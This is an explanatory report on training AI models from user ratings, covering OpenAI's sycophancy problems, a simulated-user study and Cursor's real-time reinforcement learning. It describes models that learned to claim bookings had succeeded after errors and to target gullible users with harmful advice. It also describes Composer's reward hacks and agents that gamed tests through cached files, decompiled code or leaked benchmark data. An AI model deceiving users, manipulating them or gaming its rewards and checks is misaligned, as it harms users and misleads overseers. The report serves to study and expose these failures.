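In October 2025, OpenAI updated the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in inadequate responses to people in distress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that by September 2026 the company was also testing how models handle emotional reliance among users under 18.

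OpenAI has been less open about what it did with the thumbs data. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company announced that it had "changed how we use feedback" but did not explain the change. Its help page still allows it to train on any conversation in which a user rates a response, but this does not show whether the ratings serve as a reward, help select examples or have some other use.

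User feedback directly trains one part of GPT-5, the router that decides whether the fast model or the slower reasoning model answers each message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include when users switch models and which responses they prefer. Rapid learning is safer here because a faulty router can choose the wrong model but cannot make either model more flattering. OpenAI did not say how often it updates the router.

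OpenAI also remained under commercial pressure to please users. Some found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI defends tracking return rates by saying that people come back to a useful product. In August it said this was different from trying to maximise the time they spend in the app. But HH had also done well on daily return rates, so this measure alone would not have stopped the April release.

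Turley argued on the podcast that a user who still comes back after three months has clearly found ChatGPT valuable. Three-month retention may be a better measure, since the novelty of flattery could wear off, but it is far too slow for near-real-time updates. It would have been too slow even for GPT-4o, whose major updates came about ten weeks apart. OpenAI has not slowed its releases to wait for such results, and its leaders drew nearly the opposite lesson from April. Chen argued that nothing can replace fast feedback from real users and that a company can always revert a bad update. Turley also favoured frequent updates because a company can withdraw one that fails.

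### Should thumbs train a model at all?

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the company's explanation but thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky", because researchers do not understand all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong".

OpenAI's argument is stronger for thumbs-down ratings than for thumbs-up ratings, since BlenderBot 3 users' dislikes were also more informative than their likes. But training only on thumbs-down ratings would not remove the incentive to flatter. If users gave a thumbs-down to 3% of frank corrections and 1% of flattering replies, for example, the model would still learn to flatter because flattery drew fewer bad ratings.

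Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, objected to any reward that comes from users. He considered it a tolerable failure when a model learns to cheat on mathematics problems and produces answers that do not hold up. But a model rewarded for users' reactions can learn to manipulate those users, which is harder to detect because the people rating the model are the ones whose judgment it has influenced.

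One compromise would be to use thumbs ratings only to compare finished models. The ratings would then influence a model less than if they were used as a reward throughout training, since the developer only chooses among a few candidates. But some pressure towards flattery would remain. HH won such a comparison, and if a company repeatedly releases the version users like best, its models could become more flattering over many updates.

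Meta's experiment with hearts partly supports OpenAI's view that the balance is what matters, since the lower weight did little harm to helpfulness. But Meta's researchers could choose between the weights because they had measured helpfulness, safety and the use of "bye" separately. A developer can limit a side effect only after noticing it, which is the difficulty Lowe pointed to.

Removing user ratings would not solve that difficulty. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to make ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality more playful. The reward tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, partly because OpenAI reused the model's own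 writing as training data.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's staff noticed this at the time but were not alarmed. They identified the faulty reward only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4. They then removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training.

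## Simulated users: a model that learns to manipulate its raters

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model on thumbs ratings from simulated users. It learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage addicts to take drugs. When only 2% of the users rewarded harmful answers, it learned to recognise those users and give them harmful answers, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. The researchers posted their results in November 2024, about five months before ChatGPT's flattery problem, and revised them in February 2025. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often this happens in real products.

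### How the simulated loop worked

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. The researchers updated it in repeated rounds of KTO, the method that learns from single thumbs ratings. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model talks to simulated users.
2. A second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rates the responses from 1 to 10.
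3. The top-rated sixteenth of the conversations get a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down.
4. KTO training on these labels produces the next model, which starts a new round.

Out of 160 conversations, ten would therefore get a thumbs-up, ten a thumbs-down and 140 no rating. The researchers chose this indirect method because language models were very bad at following instructions to rate only occasionally. The ratings were always for the newest version of the chatbot.

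Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and no run used the same one twice, so the chatbot could not memorise which answers scored well. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually played the user, but GPT-4o-mini took that role for advice on risky actions because Llama was not realistic enough.

### What the model learned in each setting

The conversations covered four kinds of use and lasted only one or two turns each. At this stage, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that a chatbot could win their approval in harmful ways.

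| Setting | What the model learned | Average rating before training | Average rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | To encourage drug use, violence or theft | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Bookings | To hide errors and claim success | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on risky actions | To play down the dangers | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | To agree with extreme views | 6.76 | 9.62 |

A developer who watched only user satisfaction would have counted all four runs as successes.

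In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it. The trained model described this as "borrowing against your future winnings" and told her how to avoid being noticed. In the advice setting, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The model replied that one missed dose would hardly matter, then congratulated the patient on skipping it. In the political setting, it agreed with a user that change requires violence and cited Stalin as an example.

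This behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Williams and colleagues were surprised, because the original model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations, and KTO can only reinforce responses that the model happens to produce.

If a company released a new version after every round, five rounds would take almost a year at GPT-4o's pace of one major update every ten weeks. With an update every five hours, they would take about a day. A slow release schedule gives only partial protection, though, because a company can run many rounds of training against a reward model before a single release.

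Some behaviors spread to other settings. The model trained only on risky advice also began to lie about bookings, and its average rating there rose from 2.91 to 7.68. But therapy users' average rating of the model trained on bookings fell from 4.30 to 3.87.

### A failed booking, step by step

In one conversation, a user wants to book an anniversary dinner for two at a rooftop restaurant. The chatbot asks for details, and the user gives the restaurant's name, a date and a time. The chatbot then calls a reservation tool, which returns an error message and an instruction not to provide false information. The user sees neither the call nor the error.

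Users tend to give the chatbot a low rating when it admits that a booking failed, but they are delighted when it claims success, and they have no way to check. After training, the model said it had "successfully booked a table" for the evening the user requested.

The original model did not lie like this, so training must have started from something milder. In another conversation, the original model called an error "just a minor hiccup" and promised to try again. If users rate vague replies like this above blunt ones, training makes the next version vaguer. That version's most misleading replies may then get the best ratings, and further rounds of training could lead the model to claim success outright. This sequence is an inference, but it fits the researchers' view that KTO is good at finding small changes in harmless replies that raise the reward.

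Besides lying, the model sometimes avoided a bad rating by trying to talk the user out of the booking, or by carrying on as if it had never called the tool and asking for more details.

The couple would discover the lie when they arrived at the restaurant, but by then a fast training loop could already have used their thumbs-up. Delaying training would help only if their later complaint reached the developer and replaced the original rating. In this case, the developer could catch the lie sooner by comparing the chatbot's claim with the tool's error message.

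### Targeting the few who reward harm

Any user can be fooled by a lie about an error they can't see, but in therapy-like conversations, many people would prefer an honest answer to encouragement of a habit they want to give up. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of gameable users, who still rewarded support for their harmful wishes, and other users, who rewarded appropriate advice.

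Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature keeps. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful advice and behave normally with the rest.

The researchers illustrated this with two versions of a restaurant owner named Mateo, who wanted help because he kept shouting at his staff and his wife. Both versions used the same message and mostly the same notes about him, but one set of notes described him as open to feedback and the other as believing the chatbot was infallible. The model praised the first Mateo's courage and suggested exploring the causes of his anger. It told the second to shout more often.

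The average ratings show why a developer might overlook this:

| Therapy model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with 100% gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The model trained only on gameable users did so badly with everyone else that a company would soon notice. The model trained on the mixture got higher ratings from both groups than the original model. In a population with 2% gameable users, the average rating would rise from 6.74 to 7.13, and nearly 90% of that increase would come from users it treated well.

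Reading a sample of conversations might not reveal the problem either. If the model harmed every gameable user and nobody else, a reviewer who read 50 random therapy conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harm.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' blog post about the experiment, argues that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A model can learn to discuss Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. By this reasoning, a product with a billion users could supply plenty of examples even if only one user in 10,000, or 100,000 people, were gameable. The experiment did not test shares that small.

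The notes made gameable users unusually easy to identify, so the researchers tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable:

- **An arbitrary trait.** The notes mentioned a liking for red if the user was gameable and for blue if not. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
- **The first message alone.** The model had no notes. It learned quickly when the two groups wrote noticeably different messages. When the differences were subtle, it had trouble telling the groups apart until it had seen a second message.
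- **No initial difference.** Both groups began with identical messages, and the model had to learn about users from their replies. It behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with gameable users, and in about 20% of those with other users.

These variants show that the model did not need an explicit label to identify gameable users. But it made more mistakes when the cues were weak, and ordinary users rated it lower when it mistook them for gameable ones. When only 2% of users are gameable, such mistakes would lower its ratings far more often, so weak cues might not be enough for targeting.

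### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained models, in which higher scores are worse. The first measures how much a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether its feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution becomes more positive when the user claims to like the work. The third has the model complete 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each, and counts how many led to at least one toxic completion.

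| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The therapy and politics models trained only on gameable users scored somewhat worse than the original on two of the tests. The booking model scored the same as before, although it had learned to lie. The therapy model that targeted 2% of users appeared slightly safer than the original, because the test questions did not include the notes that triggered its harmful behaviour.

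A company could add such notes to its tests. In the comments below their blog post, the researchers estimated that a developer could afford to test a model regularly with every user's stored memory. They expected this to detect some of the harmful behaviour, but probably not all of it.

### Two remedies that only partly worked

The researchers **added safety data** in every round, using examples of good and bad answers from two public datasets, to help the model retain its earlier training. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did not solve the problem, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

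Adding safety data also made the harm harder to detect. The therapy model trained with it scored 0.06 and 0.24 on the sycophancy tests and 0.04 for toxicity, all better than the original model. It had learned to do well on the kind of question found in the tests, but it still encouraged gameable users to harm themselves. A company that relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had fixed the problem.

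Filtering with a judge model was more effective. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried asking it a simple question about harm, giving it a list of written principles, and having it score harm from 1 to 5, then removing conversations that scored above 2. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best.

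In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false success, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but was slightly worried about reading subtitles. The booking tool failed, and the model suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass. The user might have taken this for thoughtful advice and never learned about the error. The judge model let many such replies through, even though it had access to the error and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

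The filter failed differently in therapy and politics, where the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations but the chatbot still learned to produce harmful answers from the remaining borderline ones. If users consistently prefer the slightly more indulgent of two acceptable replies, a model may learn that indulgence is good and become much more indulgent. A developer would then have to remove the worst examples and also correct the pattern in the ratings, which the researchers consider much harder.

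In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the project, Carroll (2024) compares suppressing manipulation to whack-a-mole. As long as users' ratings reward manipulation, a developer who suppresses one form may get a subtler one. A listener asked whether a company could identify gameable users and exclude them from training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit but had no ready answer. Excluding those users would remove much of the incentive in the therapy setting, but it would not help with bookings, where every user is gameable.

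### How far the simulation resembles a real product

Parts of the simulation are artificial. The booking tool always fails, and users who take a risky action always enjoy it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this but say they wanted to find out whether manipulation could emerge in plausible situations, not how common it would be.

One objection is that real people would not reward such terrible advice. The paper replies that only a small minority would have to, given the result with 2% of users. It also lists reasons why people might give misleading ratings. Some like to hear that they are right, some judge an answer before its consequences appear, and nobody can see everything a chatbot does. These points are reasonable, and the booking case depends least on unusual users. But the reply about minorities assumes that the model can recognise the minority, which was easiest when the notes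 practically identified them.

The simulated ratings were also more consistent than real ones. In three of the settings, a copy of the model being trained played every user. The chatbot may therefore have learned to exploit that model's quirks as well as weaknesses that people share. Real users rate few responses and disagree with each other, so a chatbot would probably need much more data to learn the same behavior from them.

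Another difference is that users' approval was almost the only reward in the simulations, while Meta and OpenAI combined users' ratings with other rewards, including ones for helpfulness and safety. The experiment with added safety data comes closest to this arrangement, and its poor result is a reason for concern. But it doesn't test the arrangement directly, because the safety examples came from other conversations and did not penalise the harmful replies.

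Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2024, but the researchers found a similar increase in harmful behaviour in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They also got similar results with another training method, though the models learned more slowly and less reliably. They expect stronger methods to make manipulation more effective, because the problem comes from the ratings. They tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to test this prediction.

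Williams and colleagues did not involve human users, explaining that repeatedly deploying such a model to real people would be expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They instead cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. Those people were evaluating answers for the researchers, and the models had no information about them individually. A deployed chatbot can gather a lot of information about the user who rates it, which is why Williams and colleagues think user feedback is easier to exploit than paid ratings.

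They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including one run by Chai Research. This suggests a link, but these platforms also attract people looking for companionship, and nobody has shown that the training caused the chatbots' behaviour.

### Later experiments and evidence from real users

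Later studies have tested parts of the argument, but none described here repeats the whole experiment with a large current model or with real users.

In the closest follow-up, *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) again used Llama 3 8B and KTO. They rewarded models for behaviour such as complying with harmful requests, then gave them written principles that forbade it. As training progressed, the models increasingly broke the principles and produced reasoning that made this seem acceptable. Rewriting the system prompt, OpenAI's first response in April 2025, may therefore fail to undo bad training.

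*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) examines milder feedback. Its simulated users give only encouragement or make harmless requests about style, and they accept refusals without complaint. The model trains on this feedback continuously. The paper concludes that such repeated training can gradually misalign a model even if the feedback is benign. If this holds for deployed chatbots, removing gameable users would not be enough to make continuous updating safe.

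Tests of newer models show large differences in how readily they manipulate people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) measures how often assistants push vulnerable users, such as those who are distressed or short of money. Across five test conditions, GPT-6.1-sol did so in 1.4–2.1% of cases and Gemini-3.6-Flash in 7.9–89.0%. The low figures for GPT-6.1-sol suggest that a capable model need not manipulate users. But these tests changed the models' instructions, not their weights, and a model that resists a manipulative instruction might still learn to manipulate users from thousands of ratings.

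Researchers have also begun to study manipulation with human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, Britain and India on decisions about public policy, finance and health. The experiments measure changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, which the simulation could not do, but they do not train a model on the participants' ratings.

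The best evidence about real ratings comes from Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, which looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for the user or take over personal decisions. Among rated chats, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received a thumbs-up more often than average. So some people do reward answers that may be bad for them, as the simulation assumed. The comparison does not show that such answers caused the higher ratings, because people who rely heavily on Claude may rate it more generously.

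The same study found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of the 1.5 million conversations it analysed. That rate is a sixth of the smallest share of gameable users that Williams and colleagues tested, and not every vulnerable person would reward harmful advice. But for a chatbot with a billion weekly users, one in 300 would still mean millions of conversations every week.

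## Cursor: coding models updated every few hours

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot on simulated users' reactions to its newest version. Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, has trained its models the same way on the reactions of real programmers. The company reports updating its autocomplete model about every two hours and its coding agent as often as every five hours. The agent learned at least two ways to game its reward, and Cursor's engineers corrected both. Programming suits fast training because programmers constantly judge code as they work. People using general chatbots judge responses less often, and their judgments are harder to interpret.

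### Cursor Tab and the policy gradient

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model was handling over 400 million requests a day by September 2025.

Poor suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model for this. That model calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead wanted Tab itself to stop producing poor suggestions, so it used a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning.

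In Cursor's simplified example, Tab receives 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Tab should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, since its average reward is 0.15, but not one with a 10% chance, since its average reward is −0.15. The break-even point is 25%, where one acceptance makes up for three rejections. Rewards of 0.6 for an acceptance and −0.4 for a rejection would move it to 40%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and make more suggestions there.

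The policy gradient theorem shows how to turn these rewards into changes to the weights:

∇J = average of [ R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s) ].

Here s is the state of the user's code and a is Tab's action, either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. π(a | s) is the probability that Tab takes this action, R is the reward, and J is the average reward that training is meant to increase. ∇ gives the direction to adjust the weights that increases a quantity fastest.

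For each suggestion, Cursor calculates the change to the weights that would make that suggestion more likely, then multiplies the change by the reward. The reward is 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion and −0.25 if the user rejects it, so a rejection makes the suggestion less likely. If Tab makes ten similar suggestions and users accept four, the rewards add up to 4 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, and Tab will make such suggestions more often. If users accept only one, the total is −1.5, and Tab will make them less often. Cursor can do this without knowing why users accept code, because it only has to record what they did and calculate how the weights affect Tab's own probabilities.

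Tab receives a reward of zero when it makes no suggestion, so the model learns nothing directly from those cases. If it completely stopped making some kind of suggestion, it would get no evidence that users had started to want that kind. The method therefore needs some randomness in the model's behavior.

The formula is exact only for on-policy data, so Cursor releases each new checkpoint and collects reactions to it before taking the next training step. Release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, Tab receives 25 to 33 million in that time. Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed Cursor's Ashvin Nair, also gives an interval of two hours in its summary and describes off-policy training as unstable.

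The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. The reward was designed to raise the acceptance rate, so this result cannot show whether the accepted code was any better.

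### Composer: from a reaction to a new checkpoint in five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which can search a project, edit several files and run commands to carry out a request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor extended its method from Tab to Composer.

This real-time training supplements a much larger amount of conventional training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained the model further on code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions. It also uses real sessions, mainly because a simulation can imitate a programmer's computer fairly accurately, but the programmer is harder to imitate.

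Each real-time cycle has five steps:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version automatically, partly with CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new checkpoint through Auto, a setting that chooses a model for the user.

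The cycle takes about five hours. Most interactions are short, so users react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. But the rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of them.

Sending new weights to distant data centres can also be quick. Cursor trained Composer 2 on infrastructure from Fireworks, and Fireworks' Dmytro Dzhulgakov described the process in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The full weights take up about a terabyte, but each training step changes only some of them, so a file of just the changes may be 20 times smaller. Fireworks could deliver that file within a few minutes. Dzhulgakov was describing simulated training, but a live product could use the same technique. A large assistant's size therefore probably doesn't explain why its developer updates it only every few weeks.

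Cursor reported these results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change after real-time training |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (delay) | −10.3% |

These gains are probably more meaningful than the 28% increase in hearts at Meta, though they are much smaller. Programmers have some reason to remove code that does not work, while people can leave a heart on a friendly but useless reply. Cursor did not publish the length of the test, the number of users or the margin of error. It also did not say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

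### Cursor since March 2026

Cursor's later announcements say little about real-time training. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, does not mention it and emphasises artificial tasks instead. Composer 2.5 was trained on 25 times as many of these tasks as Composer 2.

In a 2026 conference talk, *Recursive Model Improvement*, Lee Robinson of Cursor described a slower way of using feedback. Cursor sorts the weaknesses that users report through thumbs ratings and comments so that later versions can address them. It also uses this feedback, along with A/B test results, to help choose new evaluations and harder training tasks. The rewards in training come from simulated tasks rather than from the feedback itself.

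Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes joint training with SpaceXAI of a general-purpose model, also using Cursor's data: trillions of tokens, including developers' interactions with agents. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November. None of these sources shows whether the five-hour cycle is still running.

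Longer tasks may make such a cycle less useful. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to work increasingly in the background, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would judge a finished result. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, that model's training already concentrated on problems that take many hours. If a task lasts eight hours, a five-hour cycle will replace the model before the user can judge its work.

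### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

This raised Composer's average reward on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the chance of success is 30%. An honest attempt scores −0.4 on average, so an attempt that doesn't count, and therefore scores 0, is better. Tab benefits from staying silent for the same reason, but Cursor intended Tab to do that. Cursor fixed Composer's loophole by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. It did not say how it had discovered the problem.

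In the other reward hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask them never reversed. Without a correction, Composer would have edited code less and less. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, but did not publish the new version.

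Developers can easily miss a gradual change like this if they compare each checkpoint only with the one before. If every update reduced the number of edits by 1%, a single release would look harmless, but a week of updates every five hours would reduce edits by about 29%. Developers who update this often also need to compare the model with a much older version.

Training on heart reactions caused the opposite problem in Meta's models, which asked fewer follow-up questions. Composer's habits, like Meta AI's misplaced goodbyes, developed without dishonest users.

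Similar faults appear when the rewards come from simulated tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that during training on such tasks, the model began to put long passages of reasoning into code comments, or to use only the terminal. Cursor watched for such habits and occasionally added rewards to correct them. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that an early version of a new Copilot model also wrote too many comments, and that GitHub added penalties for unnecessary ones.

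### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that real-time training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because it can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects reactions and turns them into rewards. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with, since real users want their work done and will object, so each reward hack "essentially becomes a bug report". In a simulation, a cheating model just gets a higher score.

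This argument has some force, because users see when the code they asked for does not run. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and then use tricks that earn a better reward there. Real sessions are a useful check on such tricks.

However, the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and both of Composer's reward hacks arose because the reward did not. Users might well have complained about needless questions, but Cursor credits monitoring with catching the problem. Automated monitoring tools also helped Cursor's engineers find two tricks while training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing programming interface.

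Users also cannot report faults they do not see. A programmer may keep code with a security hole for months because it appears to work. The simulated booking assistant that claimed success after an error posed a similar problem, although a programmer can read the code and run tests.

Outsiders have to rely on Cursor's account of its own training. The company chose which reward hacks to describe, and did not say how long each lasted or whether it found others. Its A/B results also may not mean that Composer became a better programmer, since a larger share of its edits would persist if it avoided risky ones. Cursor changed the reward to prevent this, but its three published measures do not include how often each version edited code.

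Even careful developers can make mistakes in their own tests. Robinson told the conference that Cursor keeps its codebase, the source of most CursorBench tasks, out of training. But Cursor later admitted that it had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the codebase in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left that score out of its announcement and said it had removed the data for future models. Robinson also described agents that looked for answers to public tests in a project's history or in copies online, until Cursor hid the history and restricted their internet access. A checkpoint that finds answers this way could pass an automatic review without being any better.

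Outsiders can sometimes check a company's claims about a model. For example, Moonshot responded to earlier reports by confirming that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 (quoted in Willison, 2026). But people outside Cursor can't examine its reward function or the checkpoints it rejected, so they can't verify its account of the reward hacks in the same way.

### Why kept code says more than accepted code

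A programmer may accept a suggestion to see whether it works and delete it a minute later. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It therefore also began optimising for accepted-and-retained characters, a measure of how much suggested code stays in the user's file.

Suppose users accept a suggested closing bracket 90% of the time and a 200-character function 30% of the time, and keep half of each function they accept. Each bracket suggestion then adds an average of 0.9 retained characters, while each function suggestion adds 30. A model trained only to maximize acceptance would still mostly suggest brackets.

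GitHub reported that users accepted and kept 20% more characters of code from its new model, and that the acceptance rate rose by 12%. But counting characters could reward unnecessarily long code, so before a release GitHub also runs the generated code, has a language model judge its quality, asks its own developers to try the new model and conducts an A/B test. GitHub describes the count of retained characters as a way to evaluate models and does not say that it trains them directly on each user's edits.

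Edits can also give more detail than a single score. If a programmer accepts ten lines and rewrites one, the retention rate is 90%, and the rewritten line shows where the problem was. The model's developer can treat the edited code as better than the original and train on the pair. Some edits would mislead the model, because people also change correct code when they change their minds about what they want. Some programmers also leave bad code alone because they haven't read it. Waiting longer before measuring retention would catch more of these mistakes but slow down the updates.

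Composer 2.5 also learned from corrections that Cursor wrote. In a session with hundreds of tool calls, one mistaken call has little effect on the final reward. Cursor inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. A user's correction could in principle replace the hint, but the user may be wrong or asking for something new.

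### Learning from follow-up messages

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes a way to separate these cases in general conversation. Its method, SLIFT, has a language model split a follow-up message into parts and compare each part with the original request. Suppose a user asks for a function that averages a list of numbers, then replies that it crashes on empty lists, that shorter variable names would be nice, and that the model should now write a poem. SLIFT would sort the parts roughly as follows:

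- **Fix:** the function must handle empty lists, because any correct answer to the original request would do so.
- **Spec:** shorter names are an optional refinement, since an answer with longer names could also be correct.
- **Null:** the poem is a new request and gives no reason to change the original answer.

SLIFT trains two small sets of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. One set, the Generalist, learns from the fixes and changes the model's default behaviour. Its training loss, averaged over the tokens of the logged response, is

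KL(Generalist ‖ original model with the fix in view) + λ × KL(Generalist ‖ original model without it).

The first KL term teaches the Generalist to respond as if it had already seen the correction. The second, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* avoids training on a complete rewritten answer because a rewrite may also change the style or organisation, and the model would learn those changes too.

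The other set of weights, the Specialist, learns from the optional refinements. It reads a new request and the Generalist's answer, then either keeps the answer or suggests a revision. This way, one user's preference for short variable names doesn't have to become the default for everyone.

SLIFT reportedly performs strongly on WildFB, a collection of feedback from real chat logs, and on MemoryBench, which uses simulated feedback. It learns from stored conversations, so these tests do not show what would happen if a company used it repeatedly in a live product. The original model also has to identify which parts of a message are fixes, and if it treated a user's false correction as a fix, the error would become part of the model's default behaviour.

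### Learning from one reaction per task

In simulated training, Composer 2 made several attempts at the same problem, and the training could compare them. In real use, coding agents and chatbots usually get a reaction to only one attempt before the user moves on. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem an exploration bottleneck. Even an accurate score for one attempt doesn't show whether another approach would have worked better.

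They built a test with 3,800 training tasks in AI research and office work, and kept 400 more for a final evaluation. Their simulated user was a language model with a hidden list of criteria. After each task, it gave a single score between 0 and 1 and a written comment. An agent that failed to deliver a valid file scored zero, so agents couldn't avoid a penalty the way Composer did with its broken tool calls.

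The proposed method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, has the agent repeat a task in separate copies of the original files when spare computing power is available. The agent uses the user's reaction to write scoring criteria, scores the new attempts itself and learns by comparing them. The user does no extra work. Tan and colleagues report that this method improved two small models, Gemma4-E4B-IT and Qwen3.5-9B, more than the alternatives they tested. They also found that the agent chose better among its attempts when it could use the user's reaction.

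The setting was favourable in some respects, because the simulated user reacted to every task and judged it by fixed criteria, which the researchers call an idealised simplification. They also tested imperfect feedback, but did not use real people. The agent's own scores add another risk, because misunderstanding one reaction could affect several practice attempts. If a user praised a flattering answer, for instance, the model might practise flattery.

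### What carries over to general chat

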